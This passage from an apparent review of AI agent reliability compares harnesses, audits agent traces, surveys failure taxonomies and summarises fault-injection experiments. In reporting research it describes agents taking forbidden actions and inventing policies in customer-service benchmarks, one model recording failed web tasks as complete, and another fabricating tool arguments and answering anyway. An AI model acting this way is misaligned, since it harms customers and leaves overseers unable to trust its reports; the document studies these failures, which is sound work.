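If the 33 failed runs had passed at the rerun rate of 58 per cent, OpenCode would have solved about 19 more tasks and gained roughly 4 percentage points, around half its deficit to Claude Code. When Liu and Han excluded tasks on which either harness had hit a limit, the gap shrank by a similar amount, from 7.9 to 3.4 points. The remaining gap may be due to chance or some other difference between the harnesses.

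Harness-Bench offers indirect support. Yao and colleagues set the response-length limit to the maximum each model supports, and Qwen3.8-27B did better in OpenCode than in any other harness. Their tasks were different, so the comparison can't settle the matter, but it fits the idea that the setting did much of the harm. It also shows that a claim that OpenCode is good or bad for Qwen means little without the configuration.

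The medical study similarly found that harnesses differed mostly in how often they delivered any answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On the questions that every harness answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs.

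### Cost and rare faults behind equal scores

Two harnesses with similar pass rates can differ greatly in cost. On the 45 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8 per cent more per attempt than the cheapest.

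Liu and Han attribute these differences to the fixed text that the harness sends with every request, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. The fixed text is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a harness with little fixed text can still use the most tokens if the model takes more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and each extra step sent the whole growing history again.

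Using more money or tokens doesn't reliably produce better results. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about three times as much to run in the Nanobot harness as in OpenClaw, but it met every requirement on 25 per cent of tasks, compared with 31 per cent in OpenClaw. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with nearly the same success rate.

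Average scores also hide how often an agent completes a task in full. In Harness-Bench, Codex and OpenCode averaged 68.6 and 70.3 with GLM-5.3, but Codex met every requirement on 22.3 per cent of the tasks and OpenCode on 35.8 per cent. That difference might not matter to someone who reviews and finishes the agent's work, but it would matter a great deal to a shop that lets the agent pay refunds unattended.

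A harness component can also be vital without affecting the average score if it is rarely needed. Wang and colleagues found that, under normal limits, the commercial harnesses summarised their history in only 2 to 5 per cent of runs. They then built a test harness with a smaller limit and switched summaries off. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 browser runs, and the average score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. Comparing the commercial harnesses on short tasks would not have revealed this drop.

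Single-session tests also miss faults such as Claude Code's idle-session bug. When Liu and Han tested a year-old version of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, it passed 34 of the 45 hardest tasks, while the current version passed 35 or 36. This is good evidence that the two versions are about equally capable of fixing bugs in a single session, but the test didn't measure what happens when a user returns to an idle session.

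Even the most precise result in these studies does not rule out the double refund. The interval for the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent reaches 1.2 points, so a harness that pays twice in 1 per cent of its runs could go undetected. The benchmark also has no payment service, so it cannot check for duplicate refunds directly.

Harness-Bench does inspect the records agents leave, and one of its cases resembles the shop's problem. An agent had to collect application documents, and one applicant had sent a revised CV and a declaration that was still valid. GPT-5.6 Luna in the Hermes harness downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing, and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. It then verified the files it had saved and found nothing wrong, because the register and the reminder agreed. The same model in Goose kept both documents. With this model,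 the two harnesses' average scores differed by 0.3 points.

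## Audits of what agents did step by step

The average scores in Harness-Bench did not show that GPT-5.6 Luna had lost the declaration, and someone had to look at the files to find out. In an audit, people or programs do this for a whole set of runs, going through each trace to work out where the run went wrong. The cause is hard to identify because a wrong answer looks the same whether a tool returned a bad value or the agent mishandled a good one.

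### An answer key made from the tools themselves

Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a way around this problem in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*. The team, from the University of Michigan and General Motors, works on ultrasonic welding, which joins metal parts by vibrating them under pressure, for instance in battery assembly. Its existing monitoring software uses sensor signals from each weld to predict whether the welding tool is new, worn or damaged, and whether the metal surface was clean. The researchers left this software unchanged, gave agents access to it through ten tools, and asked questions about batches of welds, such as which weld in a list of eight is the first whose tool isn't new. They computed the correct answers by applying each question's rule directly to the software's predictions.

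On conditions missing from its training data, the monitor got the state of the tool right 92 per cent of the time, but the state of the surface only 57 per cent. Its mistakes appear in both the agent's data and the answer key, so they can't cause a good answer to be marked wrong. Any remaining error comes from the agent failing to collect the values, attaching them to the wrong weld, or misapplying the rule. The grader only checks for an exact match, so no human or model has to judge the answer. The drawback is that an answer marked correct may still be false about the actual weld.

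Ajenifujah and colleagues call all the remaining errors "orchestration" errors, by which they mean errors in the model's own decisions about which tools to call, on which welds, and when to stop. Their finding that every failure arose in orchestration therefore doesn't show that the orchestration layer was at fault.

Six models each attempted six tasks three times, for 18 attempts per model. Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) were correct on all 54 of their attempts, and o4-mini was correct on 17 of 18. The older gpt-4.1-mini was correct on 12 of 18, and gpt-4.1 on 7 of 18, or 39 per cent. A short script would answer every task correctly, because the researchers used one to produce the answer key.

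They then repeated four of the tasks with more detailed logging and replayed every failure. Of 72 attempts, 15 failed:

| Kind of failure | Count | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 10 | The agent never obtained the value that decides the answer |
| Aggregation | 4 | The agent obtained that value but still gave the wrong answer |
| Tool use | 1 | The agent invented arguments for a tool that takes none |

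Every valid value from a tool matched the one in the key. In the tool-use failure, o4-mini passed made-up sensor readings to a summary tool in seven of eight calls. The harness rejected all seven with an explicit error, but the model named a weld anyway.

Even an exact answer key can be debatable. One question asked which of eight welds showed the most wear, but five had a probability of almost exactly 1, so the answer depended on a rule for ties. When the researchers reworded the questions, Opus 4.7 got this one wrong in 9 of 27 attempts, after treating a difference of less than three billionths as real. An early version of the test also allowed only 25 tool calls for tasks that can take 24, so the limit could have caused some failures. The researchers raised it to 60.

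### Eight loads and one reading

The most common failure depends on how the tools handle state. The agent has to load a weld before reading anything about it, because the reading tools take no weld number and always act on the weld loaded last. In one trace, gpt-4.1 had to find the first weld in the list whose tool wasn't new. The correct answer was the fourth weld, number 12891.

1. The model requests eight loads at once, one for each weld. The software carries them out in order, and each load replaces the one before it, so only the eighth weld remains.
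2. The model asks for a classification. The tool returns a valid prediction for the eighth weld.
3. The model answers with the first weld in the list, number 12798.

The agent used 9 of its 60 tool calls and 3 of its 40 turns, so it hadn't run out of either. No tool raised an error, and a technician would have had no reason to doubt the answer. gpt-4.1 did the same in all three attempts at this question. Sonnet 4.6 loaded and classified one weld at a time and stopped at the fourth.

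Nine of the 15 failures ended with the first weld in the list. All nine came from the two GPT-4.1 models and followed eight loads in a row. The audit classifies five of them as incomplete coverage and four as aggregation, although all nine appear to show the same pattern of behaviour.

The traces don't show why the models chose the first weld, but a tie-breaking rule is a plausible reason on two of the questions. If an agent loads eight welds and then takes eight readings, all eight readings describe the last weld and are therefore equal. The prompts for those two questions told the agent to choose the first weld in the list if several tied, so a model with eight equal readings would reach the wrong answer by following its instructions.

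### Turning parallel calls off

In October 2026, Ajenifujah and colleagues tested whether the batch of loads was responsible. By default, the API lets a model request several tool calls in one turn. gpt-4.1 answered 25 of 60 questions correctly with this default and all 60 with parallel calls disabled.

The difference is too large to be explained by chance. But the 60 attempts are ten repetitions of the same six tasks, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. Even on these six, 60 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 per cent.

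This was an interaction failure, because it required both a model that loads everything at once and tools that store only one item. Three other models made no errors on the same tasks with the same software, so the layer alone does not explain the failure. The case for a model failure is stronger, since the other models handled the same tool descriptions, and a model with one prediction for eight welds could have detected that seven were missing. But the model that failed made no errors once the harness sent a different setting.

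The experiment doesn't establish exactly how turning off parallel calls helps. Doing so spaces out the loads, but it also lets the model see each result before deciding on the next call. The researchers are working on a version with tools that take the weld's number as an argument, which would separate the two explanations by removing the hidden state while leaving parallel calls on. They don't report testing the setting on gpt-4.1-mini, which made the same mistake.

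Liu and Han's finding that whole harnesses are nearly interchangeable may not apply to an agent that uses a company's older software, where the model has to keep track of a hidden "current item". Their coding harnesses are mature products, and their models usually worked through files and a shell, where a command normally names the file it acts on. This difference may explain why their finding seems to conflict with a change of 58 percentage points from one setting.

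### Successes that broke a rule

The wrong welds counted as failures, but an agent can also get full marks for a run that its operator would not accept. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success". They looked for it in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that mainly compares the final state of the database with the correct one. If the refund agent paid the right 30 dollars but wrongly told the customer that the shop never refunds shipping, the database would still be correct.

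One audit ran three models four times on each task in two settings, an online shop and an airline. GPT-5 then judged each transcript on six points: whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions. A run passed the stricter test only if the benchmark counted it as a success and the judge found no fault.

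| Model and setting | Success by the benchmark | Success with all six checks | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Under the benchmark's own scoring, Mistral beats Kimi in the shop. With the six checks, Kimi comes out ahead.

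"Corrupt" is a strong word for some of these cases. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline cases by hand. Forbidden or non-compliant actions made up 24 to 35 per cent of the violations, depending on the model. The rest mostly concerned what the agent told the customer, such as an invented rule or a wrong price. The six checks also give a small misstatement the same weight as an unauthorised refund, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

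The manual review confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent of the judge's verdicts. But it covered only runs that the judge had already flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. The review also found a fault in the test software. The language model that plays the customer in τ-bench sometimes put the signal that ends the conversation in the same message as its consent to an action. The software then stopped the run before the agent could act, and some of these runs counted as successes.

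Coding agents can also pass tests despite working poorly. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs in which an agent in the OpenHands harness fixed a bug and passed the tests. It classified 10.7 per cent as "lucky passes", where the agent had, for example, repeated failed edits blindly, undone its own progress, or never checked the result. The share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 per cent across eight models.

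The 10.7 per cent can't be compared with the 27 to 78 per cent on τ-bench, because these agents broke no rule and their patches passed. The figure also depends on a cut-off in a quality score, which Sahoo and colleagues chose for how well it separated passing from failing runs in a pilot. The score partly measures how closely a run resembles other successful runs on the same task, so an unusual but sensible approach could lose points. Seven annotators agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93) on whether a step was exploration, editing or checking, but that is much easier to judge than whether a success was lucky.

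A grader that checks only the agent's reply misses another kind of false success, in which the reply is acceptable but the run fails the full evaluation. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, this happened with four systems on 27 to 42 of 402 tasks each, and in 650 runs across all 16 systems.

Graders also make the opposite error, failing runs that did the job. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers broke each task into conditions they could check on the website and noted when the agent had met them. This separates an agent that never finished from one that finished and then spoiled its work or failed to stop. The reviewers could not rely on the agents' own notes. In seven failed runs, GPT 5.5 had recorded that everything was complete, so the reviewers checked those runs against screenshots and the results of its actions.

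### Taxonomies of failure

Researchers sort failures into categories to compare them across many systems. Much of this work starts from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Six expert annotators studied runs of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design or specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88, and a language model applying the same labels agreed with them at a kappa of 0.77.

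Others have found agreement harder to reach. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds sorted failures into just four categories derived from MAST. Their kappa for the main category was 0.62. All three picked the same step to intervene at in 74 per cent of runs, and at least two did in 96 per cent. People seem to agree more easily on where a run went wrong than on what kind of mistake it was.

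MAST's categories also suit some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that belong to different parties and keep their information private. Some of their failures have no equivalent in MAST, such as one agent never discovering what another can do. MAST's category for lost conversation history applies to agents that share a process, which these agents don't. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a group of forecasting agents drifted towards a compromise estimate, which didn't fit any single MAST category.

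#### Faults in the source code

MAST covers what agents say and do during a run. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied the software instead in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They collected 13,602 bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 open-source projects, analysed a random sample of 385, and identified 34 types of fault in four areas.

| Area | Faults | Examples |
|---|---|---|
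| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Incompatible packages, suppressed errors |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Wrong model settings, loops that don't end |
| Context and memory | 67 | Misread data formats, corrupted records |
| Tools and integration | 62 | Invalid requests, missing permissions |

The most common root causes were mismatched data formats, at 28 per cent, and changes in the packages that the software depends on, at 22 per cent. State management accounted for 14 per cent. The study reports kappas of 0.83 and 0.86 for agreement on selecting and classifying the projects, not on the faults. Two researchers classified the faults in batches of 25 and settled disagreements by discussion.

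Most of these faults would count as orchestration-layer faults or sit close to that layer. This may not contradict the audits that attribute failures to the model, because the sample consists of bugs that developers could fix in code, and a patch to the framework can't fix a model's poor judgement. The sample also includes many faults that stop the software from being installed or started. With one of those, the refund agent would never reach a customer. Only 7 per cent of the symptoms were odd behaviour by a running agent, often without a crash. The handling of state caused half of these 24 cases.

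Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 practitioners, who rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average. Of these, 122 said that the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience. Some respondents had contributed to the same projects, so the survey is not a fully independent check. Fewer than half of the respondents had worked with agents for a year or more.

The survey is most informative where it differs from the fault counts. Practitioners gave some of their highest ratings to tool-calling and monitoring faults, although the sample contained only 11 and 5 of these, respectively. Bug reports, like postmortems, tend to miss silent failures, and practitioners also named problems that the taxonomy covers poorly: output that has a valid format but is wrong, misunderstandings between agents, runs that wait forever for human approval, and agents that keep calling services after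 they have finished. One wrote that debugging is hard because "we cannot easily see the intermediate reasoning steps or tool interactions".

#### Tool calls

In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) studied a team of three agents that reads invoices and updates a database. They sorted errors into twelve categories, combining three tools (reading scanned text, querying the database and updating it) with four kinds of error: the agent fails to call the tool properly, the agent supplies wrong arguments, the tool reports an error, or the tool's output causes a failure later. They tested each model on 1,980 cases.

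Almost all failures were of the first kind, which the study calls "not initialized", although the tools themselves were working. In a manual check of 200 of these failures from three small models, the model had written an answer in prose instead of calling the tool in about 68 per cent of cases. In the rest, it had made a malformed call, for instance with the wrong tool name. The smallest Qwen model failed to call the update tool properly in 881 of the 990 cases with scanned documents, while a model about ten times larger made no errors.

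This supports the view that better models solve the problem, at least for errors of this kind. But gpt-4.1, which also had a perfect score here, answered only 25 of 60 questions about the welds, so its record with one set of tools did not predict its reliability with another.

#### System level and task level

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into two levels. System-level errors include malformed calls and blocked web pages. Task-level errors are failures of strategy, such as stopping too early. People first drafted the error categories from a sample of runs. A parser extracted the tool calls from each trace, and GPT-5 assigned the categories.

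Most errors classed as system-level come from the model rather than the orchestration layer. On four search benchmarks with about 100 tasks each, the agent MiroThinker-30B had 7,242 steps with a system-level error. In 64 per cent of them, the model had picked an unsuitable tool, for example by typing a web address into a search engine. Websites that block automated visitors, which are clearly outside the model, accounted for 16 per cent.

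More system-level errors did not mean worse results either. On the GAIA benchmark, 72 per cent of the steps had a system-level error, yet the agent answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, 25 per cent of the steps had one, and the agent answered 17 per cent of the questions correctly. The questions differ in difficulty, but many of these errors evidently do little harm because the agent tries something else.

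Task-level errors differed sharply between systems. On the XBench-DS benchmark, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 runs, while MiroThinker did so in one. Among agents that write research reports, one framework drifted away from the question in 51 of 100 reports, and another made unsupported claims in 80 of 100. The two frameworks used different models, so the comparison can't separate the framework's effect from the model's.

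#### The same failure in four schemes

None of these studies classified the wrong weld or the double refund from the earlier examples. Applying their definitions gives roughly the following.

| Taxonomy | Wrong weld after eight loads | Refund paid twice by the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Inadequate checking | Invisible in the agents' conversation |
| Shah and colleagues | Agent lifecycle and state | Failure handling |
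| Huang and colleagues | Misleading tool output | No category |
| Yu and colleagues | Task level, stopping too early | No category |

The wrong weld gets four different labels, each suggesting a different remedy: a verification step, a change to how state is handled, a better tool, or a more persistent model. None of them suggests the remedy that worked, which was one call per turn. The double refund fits clearly only in the taxonomy based on source code, because the others start from what the agent did, and the agent did nothing wrong.

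### From labels to causes and rates

A label describes an event in a run, but that event may not have affected the outcome. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), MAST's label for incorrect verification applied to 66 per cent of the failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash and 14 per cent of the successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it applied to 94 per cent of the failures but also to half of the successes. An audit of only those failures would have made incorrect verification look like the cause of nearly all of them. Many audits can't compare failures with successes in this way, including the one in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which labelled only failed runs.

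Yu and colleagues' figures warrant similar caution. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini answered 41 questions correctly, but the judge found only 19 of its runs free of task-level errors. At least 22 correct answers therefore came from runs in which the judge had reported such an error.

Comparing labels between failed and successful runs helps, but hard tasks may produce both bad verification and wrong answers without one causing the other. Establishing a cause requires changing one thing and running the task again. Ajenifujah and colleagues did this when they disabled parallel calls. Before that test, their traces could equally have come from a model that couldn't keep track of eight welds under any conditions. Other researchers get the same kind of evidence through fault injection, or by having a program search a trace for the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

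Each failure type's share of the total also depends on which systems are sampled. In *Ask Your Advisor*, where a weaker model can consult a stronger one, ignored advice was a common failure on coding tasks when something other than the agent decided when to consult. It was much rarer on customer-service tasks. A single agent without an advisor can't fail this way, so other types make up a larger share of its failures.

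The selection of runs matters just as much. *SearchAuditor* (2026) is one of the larger audits, with 1,243 failed searches labelled by experts. It began with 3,500 runs and excluded 212 that ended without a gradable answer because the agent ran out of context, reached the turn limit, or hit an unrecoverable tool error. These are the runs in which the orchestration layer is most likely to have contributed to the failure. All the remaining failures ended in a wrong answer, and the categories describe how the agent searched for evidence and used it. Because runs without a gradable answer were excluded, the category shares in the final table could have stayed the same even if a harness had cut off every fifth search.

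## Experiments that inject faults into tools, messages and state

Fault injection gives the causal evidence that audits lack. The tester keeps the task, the model and the input the same, breaks one part at a chosen step, and compares the outcome with fault-free runs. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, argues for injecting these faults because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

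### What to compare a broken run with

A single fault-free run is a poor standard of comparison, because agents vary so much by chance. In Kraishan's experiment, six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, with at most one faulty tool call per run. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. After a timeout, 59.6 per cent of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, which is within this ordinary variation. So were the results for renamed parameters and wrong values. Only removing a tool clearly did damage, lowering the agreement to 39.9 per cent.

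Li built pairs of simulated worlds in which a request timed out with the same message. The service had carried out the request in one world but not in the other. The agent's next action was the same in 87 per cent of the pairs, about as often as in two runs of a single world (82 per cent). The agents evidently couldn't tell the worlds apart, so nothing in the test had revealed whether the request was carried out.

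*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) recorded 96 model responses and replayed them through different versions of the orchestration layer. No model ran during the fault tests, so the differences between versions had to come from the software.

### Kinds of fault

Faults differ in what they disturb and in whether an error reaches the agent.

| What the fault disturbs | With an error | Without an error |
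|---|---|---|
| Availability | A service refuses further requests | A search returns nothing although records exist |
| Timing | A request times out | The network delivers one request twice |
| Routing | The software rejects a call to an unknown tool | A task goes to the wrong tool or agent |
| Content | A renamed field makes a call invalid | A tool returns a plausible wrong number |
| Persistent state | A database refuses a conflicting write | One agent overwrites another's update |

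A timeout shows only that no answer came, but an internal server error can mislead an agent by suggesting that a completed action failed. After such errors, the six frontier models Li tested repeated the action in 8 per cent of episodes, and two weaker models did so in 47 per cent. The frontier models almost never repeated an action when its confirmation was lost to a timeout, so the wording of the error affects even models that normally check first.

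### Recovering from visible errors

Agents cope well with many errors they can see, although some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks such as booking the cheapest flight, and graded each run by the final state of the simulated system. In a set of runs with one type of fault each, agents passed 79 of 80 with timeouts, 78 of 80 with incomplete responses and 75 of 80 with rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too fast. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but a gap of four runs could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract highlights a drop from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent, which came from rewording the tasks and not from faults.

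Gupta also compared a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with one that adds written critiques of its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the self-critical one from 35 of 52. These results give no reason to expect that more reflection helps, but the samples are too small to show that it hurts.

The timeouts were easy partly because the injector returns the error instead of running the tool. The action never takes place, so a retry is always safe and the double refund can't occur in this design.

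*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares five recovery policies on 100 artificial tasks. The policy it proposes, self-healing, classifies the fault and picks a matching remedy. It retries after a timeout, repairs invalid arguments, and fetches new data to replace stale data. It then checks the result and limits further attempts. Each eligible tool step failed with a probability set between 0 and 50 per cent.

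| Policy | Response to a fault | Success, all fault rates | Success, 40 and 50% fault rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static workflow | No adaptive recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% |
| Retry only | Tries the same thing again | 94.5% | 86.7% |
| Reasoning and acting in turn | Continues from what it observes | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| Full replanning | Discards the attempt and plans afresh | 93.8% | 85.2% |
| Self-healing | Diagnoses, applies a matching remedy, checks | 98.8% | 97.3% |

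Diagnosis mattered most when recovery attempts were limited. With one attempt, self-healing succeeded in 94.0 per cent of runs, full replanning in 88.2 per cent and retrying in 85.3 per cent. With five attempts, all three exceeded 99 per cent. In a separate test with faults at every setting, removing the classifier lowered self-healing's success rate from 99.3 to 95.7 per cent.

The main benchmark used no language model, so these figures measure only the recovery rules. Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the remedies, and they acknowledge that the tasks may suit their policy. They describe the fault schedules as matched across policies, but each fault depends partly on the policy, so two policies may have been tested on different faults in the same task. With 1,800 runs per policy, such differences should mostly average out.

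In the smaller check, a live model chose the tools, wrote the arguments and composed the answers for 15 tasks. Each task was run twice with retrying, twice with replanning and twice with self-healing. All three policies succeeded in every run, so the check doesn't show which is better.

The shop should be especially careful with the retry result. The tools in the main benchmark look up records, check evidence or calculate, so calling one twice does no harm. Babu and Agrawal recommend stricter rules, including idempotency checks, for tools that make purchases or change accounts. In Li's sandbox, where repeated actions counted as failures, automatic retries made every model perform worse.

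### Wrong values that look right

Agents are much worse at handling faults that don't produce an error. In Kraishan's runs, they treated 91.3 per cent of tool results containing an explicit error as a problem, compared with 58.8 per cent of those containing a plausible wrong value. They also raised a problem after 26.8 per cent of calls that had succeeded normally, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values probably reflected general suspicion. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference to the two models that received it.

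The wrong values barely affected the final state of the system because the injector changed only what the agent read. The harm was in what the agent then told the user, so a grader that checks only the database would pass such a run.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, measured how corrupted tool results affect agents' answers. Their agents analysed small data tables, for instance to find the store with the highest revenue. The tool computed the right result, but the test software changed it before the agent received it, for example by attaching the correct amount to the wrong store. The source table stayed intact, so the agent could find the correct result by checking the table again. On 118 tasks with a GPT model, the success rate fell from 92–99 per cent to 59–67 per cent, depending on the framework around the model.

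With Claude Haiku 4.5, a second, independent attempt raised success under these faults from 89 to 100 per cent. When the second attempt instead started from the first answer, with an instruction to verify it, success was only 90 per cent by automatic scoring. Human graders rated the two methods equally on a subset of 20 tasks, so the difference between them is uncertain.

The second attempt worked because the test corrupted only the first eligible result, so later calls could return correct data. Tao and Yin confirmed this on 24 other tasks by controlling what data was returned the second time. With clean data, starting again gave the right answer in 48 of 48 runs, and reviewing the earlier work did so in 47 of 48. When the same field was still wrong, both methods scored 0 of 48. In a larger test with repeated corruption, agents checked and still gave the corrupted answer in 101 runs. In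 78 of these, every relevant check had returned corrupted data. For the refund agent, querying the same faulty order database twice is therefore no protection, but comparing it with the payment service's records might be.

Stronger models seem to do better when the correct information is available, though not uniformly. On Tao and Yin's 34 numerical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 68 to 85 per cent of the time under corruption, compared with 32 to 62 for GPT-5.4-mini and 38 to 68 for Qwen3.6-35B. Extra reasoning helped less in Kraishan's experiment, where the reasoning versions of three models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, changed their next action more often, and recovered about equally well. None of these models is among the strongest now available, so the best current ones may well do better.

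### Misrouted tasks and the spread of a fault

In a multi-stage pipeline, one stage's plausible answer becomes the next stage's input. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined how a task can be misrouted and how far an error then spreads.

The routing test had 26 tasks, each of which needed one of four treatments, such as a direct tool call or division into smaller tasks. A router based on keywords and flags correctly handled all 16 tasks with accurate flags but none of the 10 with missing or misleading ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the task descriptions and got all 26 right. A simple word-matching program that also read the descriptions got all 10 difficult tasks right, so the shop could fix this kind of orchestration-layer failure without a better model. Chen and colleagues designed those 10 tasks to defeat the flags, so the router's score on them shows that such failures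 can happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

To measure how faults spread, the researchers used a chain of arithmetic steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. They inserted a fault near the start and counted the later steps that came out wrong, a number they call the cascade radius. The chain simulates a team of agents, but a single Claude agent performed every step, and the faults were changes to its prompts. The researchers then presented the same arithmetic as a loan application passing through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager.

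| Injected fault | Correct final result, arithmetic | Correct final result, loan application | Later stages corrupted, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 40% | 1.4 |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% | 2 |

When the tool failed, the model did the sum itself. When delegation was ambiguous, meaning that the instruction left the intended operation unclear, the model guessed the operation correctly in about a third of the runs. With 30 runs per fault, the true rate could be anywhere from 13 to 47 per cent. The other three faults always ruined the result. Retrying didn't help because the fault was still in the prompt, and retrying also delayed detection.

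The average cascade radius grew from 0.9 in three-stage chains to 4.7 in seven-stage chains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this largely follows from the design. If every stage depends on the one before and nobody corrects the error, a longer chain has more stages to corrupt. The results for ambiguous delegation are more informative because the model sometimes stopped the error. In the seven-stage chain, ambiguous delegation corrupted an average of 3.7 later stages out of a possible 5.

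Instructing the model to detect and correct anomalies helped it recover from hidden faults mainly when it also had a trusted copy of the earlier value. With both, it recovered in 67 per cent of runs. When the researchers kept the instruction but withheld the trusted value, recovery fell to 8 per cent, about the same as with neither. The comparison has only 24 pairs of runs, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. As in Tao and Yin's test, the agent needed correct evidence to recover.

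A stronger model did not help here either. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from ambiguous delegation in 10 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5 and 33 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, though these differences could be due to chance. All three models failed every time with polluted context and premature action.

### Crashes, half-finished writes and conflicting updates

The most awkward faults leave a lasting change that the agent doesn't know about. Xu interrupted the software that runs the tools, for example just after an action had taken effect but before the software had recorded it. The full version recorded each action before sending it, attached a stable key that the target system recognised, and afterwards queried the target for the outcome. In 200 cases with a crash or a replayed request, it never repeated an action, while three simpler versions each repeated 117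 actions.

Xu then removed the last of these protections, the enquiry to the target system. The keys still prevented duplicates, but in all 100 crashes after an action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened. In the refund example, a key would stop the second payment, but the shop still wouldn't know whether the first had gone through. The full version completed only about a seventh as many operations per second as the most basic version. Because it did not close a case without saved evidence, faults in saving that evidence also left 75 of 100 cases unresolved.

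A write can also stop halfway. Li made a database time out after inserting the first half of a batch of rows. Resending the whole batch duplicates those rows, and four models did this in 25 per cent of episodes. The duplicates disappeared when the database accepted a key and could resume an interrupted batch.

Letting agents check whether an action went through can lead to more duplicates. Among the frontier models, the duplicate rate was 13 per cent for actions the agent could not check, compared with 28 to 31 per cent for non-idempotent actions it could look up afterwards. Agents without a lookup usually asked a human operator, while those with one trusted it even when the original request was still on its way. The simulated operator always knew the truth, which a real one may not. *RetryBench* (2026) covers similar cases, including pending requests and outdated lookups. It scores whether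 a retry was permissible separately from its outcome, so an unsafe retry that happens to turn out well is not counted as safe.

With several agents, a fault can arise even when each one works correctly. Suppose a customer complains about the broken vase by chat and by email, and two agents handle the messages. Both read an order record that shows no refund, and each refunds 30 dollars. *S-Bus* (2026) defines the general case, in which two agents read the same version of a record and both write to it, the second without rereading it after the first write. The second update silently replaces the first. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two agents that left a cluster of servers in a state they could not have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

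Measurements of such conflicts are still scarce. In one test in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a support ticket twice, and a second agent passed on a decision based on the first version. This happened in 3 per cent of sessions, despite a database safeguard that checks for conflicts only when an agent writes. Strict locking eliminated these outdated reads by silently dropping every conflicting operation, which could itself lose an update. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, calls for benchmarks that show how agents behave without such a safeguard.

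### From injected faults to real risk

An injection experiment estimates how often a fault leads to harm once it has occurred. The shop also needs to know how often the fault occurs:

P(duplicate refund) = P(fault) × P(duplicate refund | fault)

The frontier models in Li's experiment repeated the action in 56 per cent of episodes with a delayed request. At that rate, a shop where one refund request in 1,000 is delayed can expect 560 duplicates per million refunds. If one in 100,000 is delayed, it can expect 5.6. None of these experiments measured how often such faults occur in real use.

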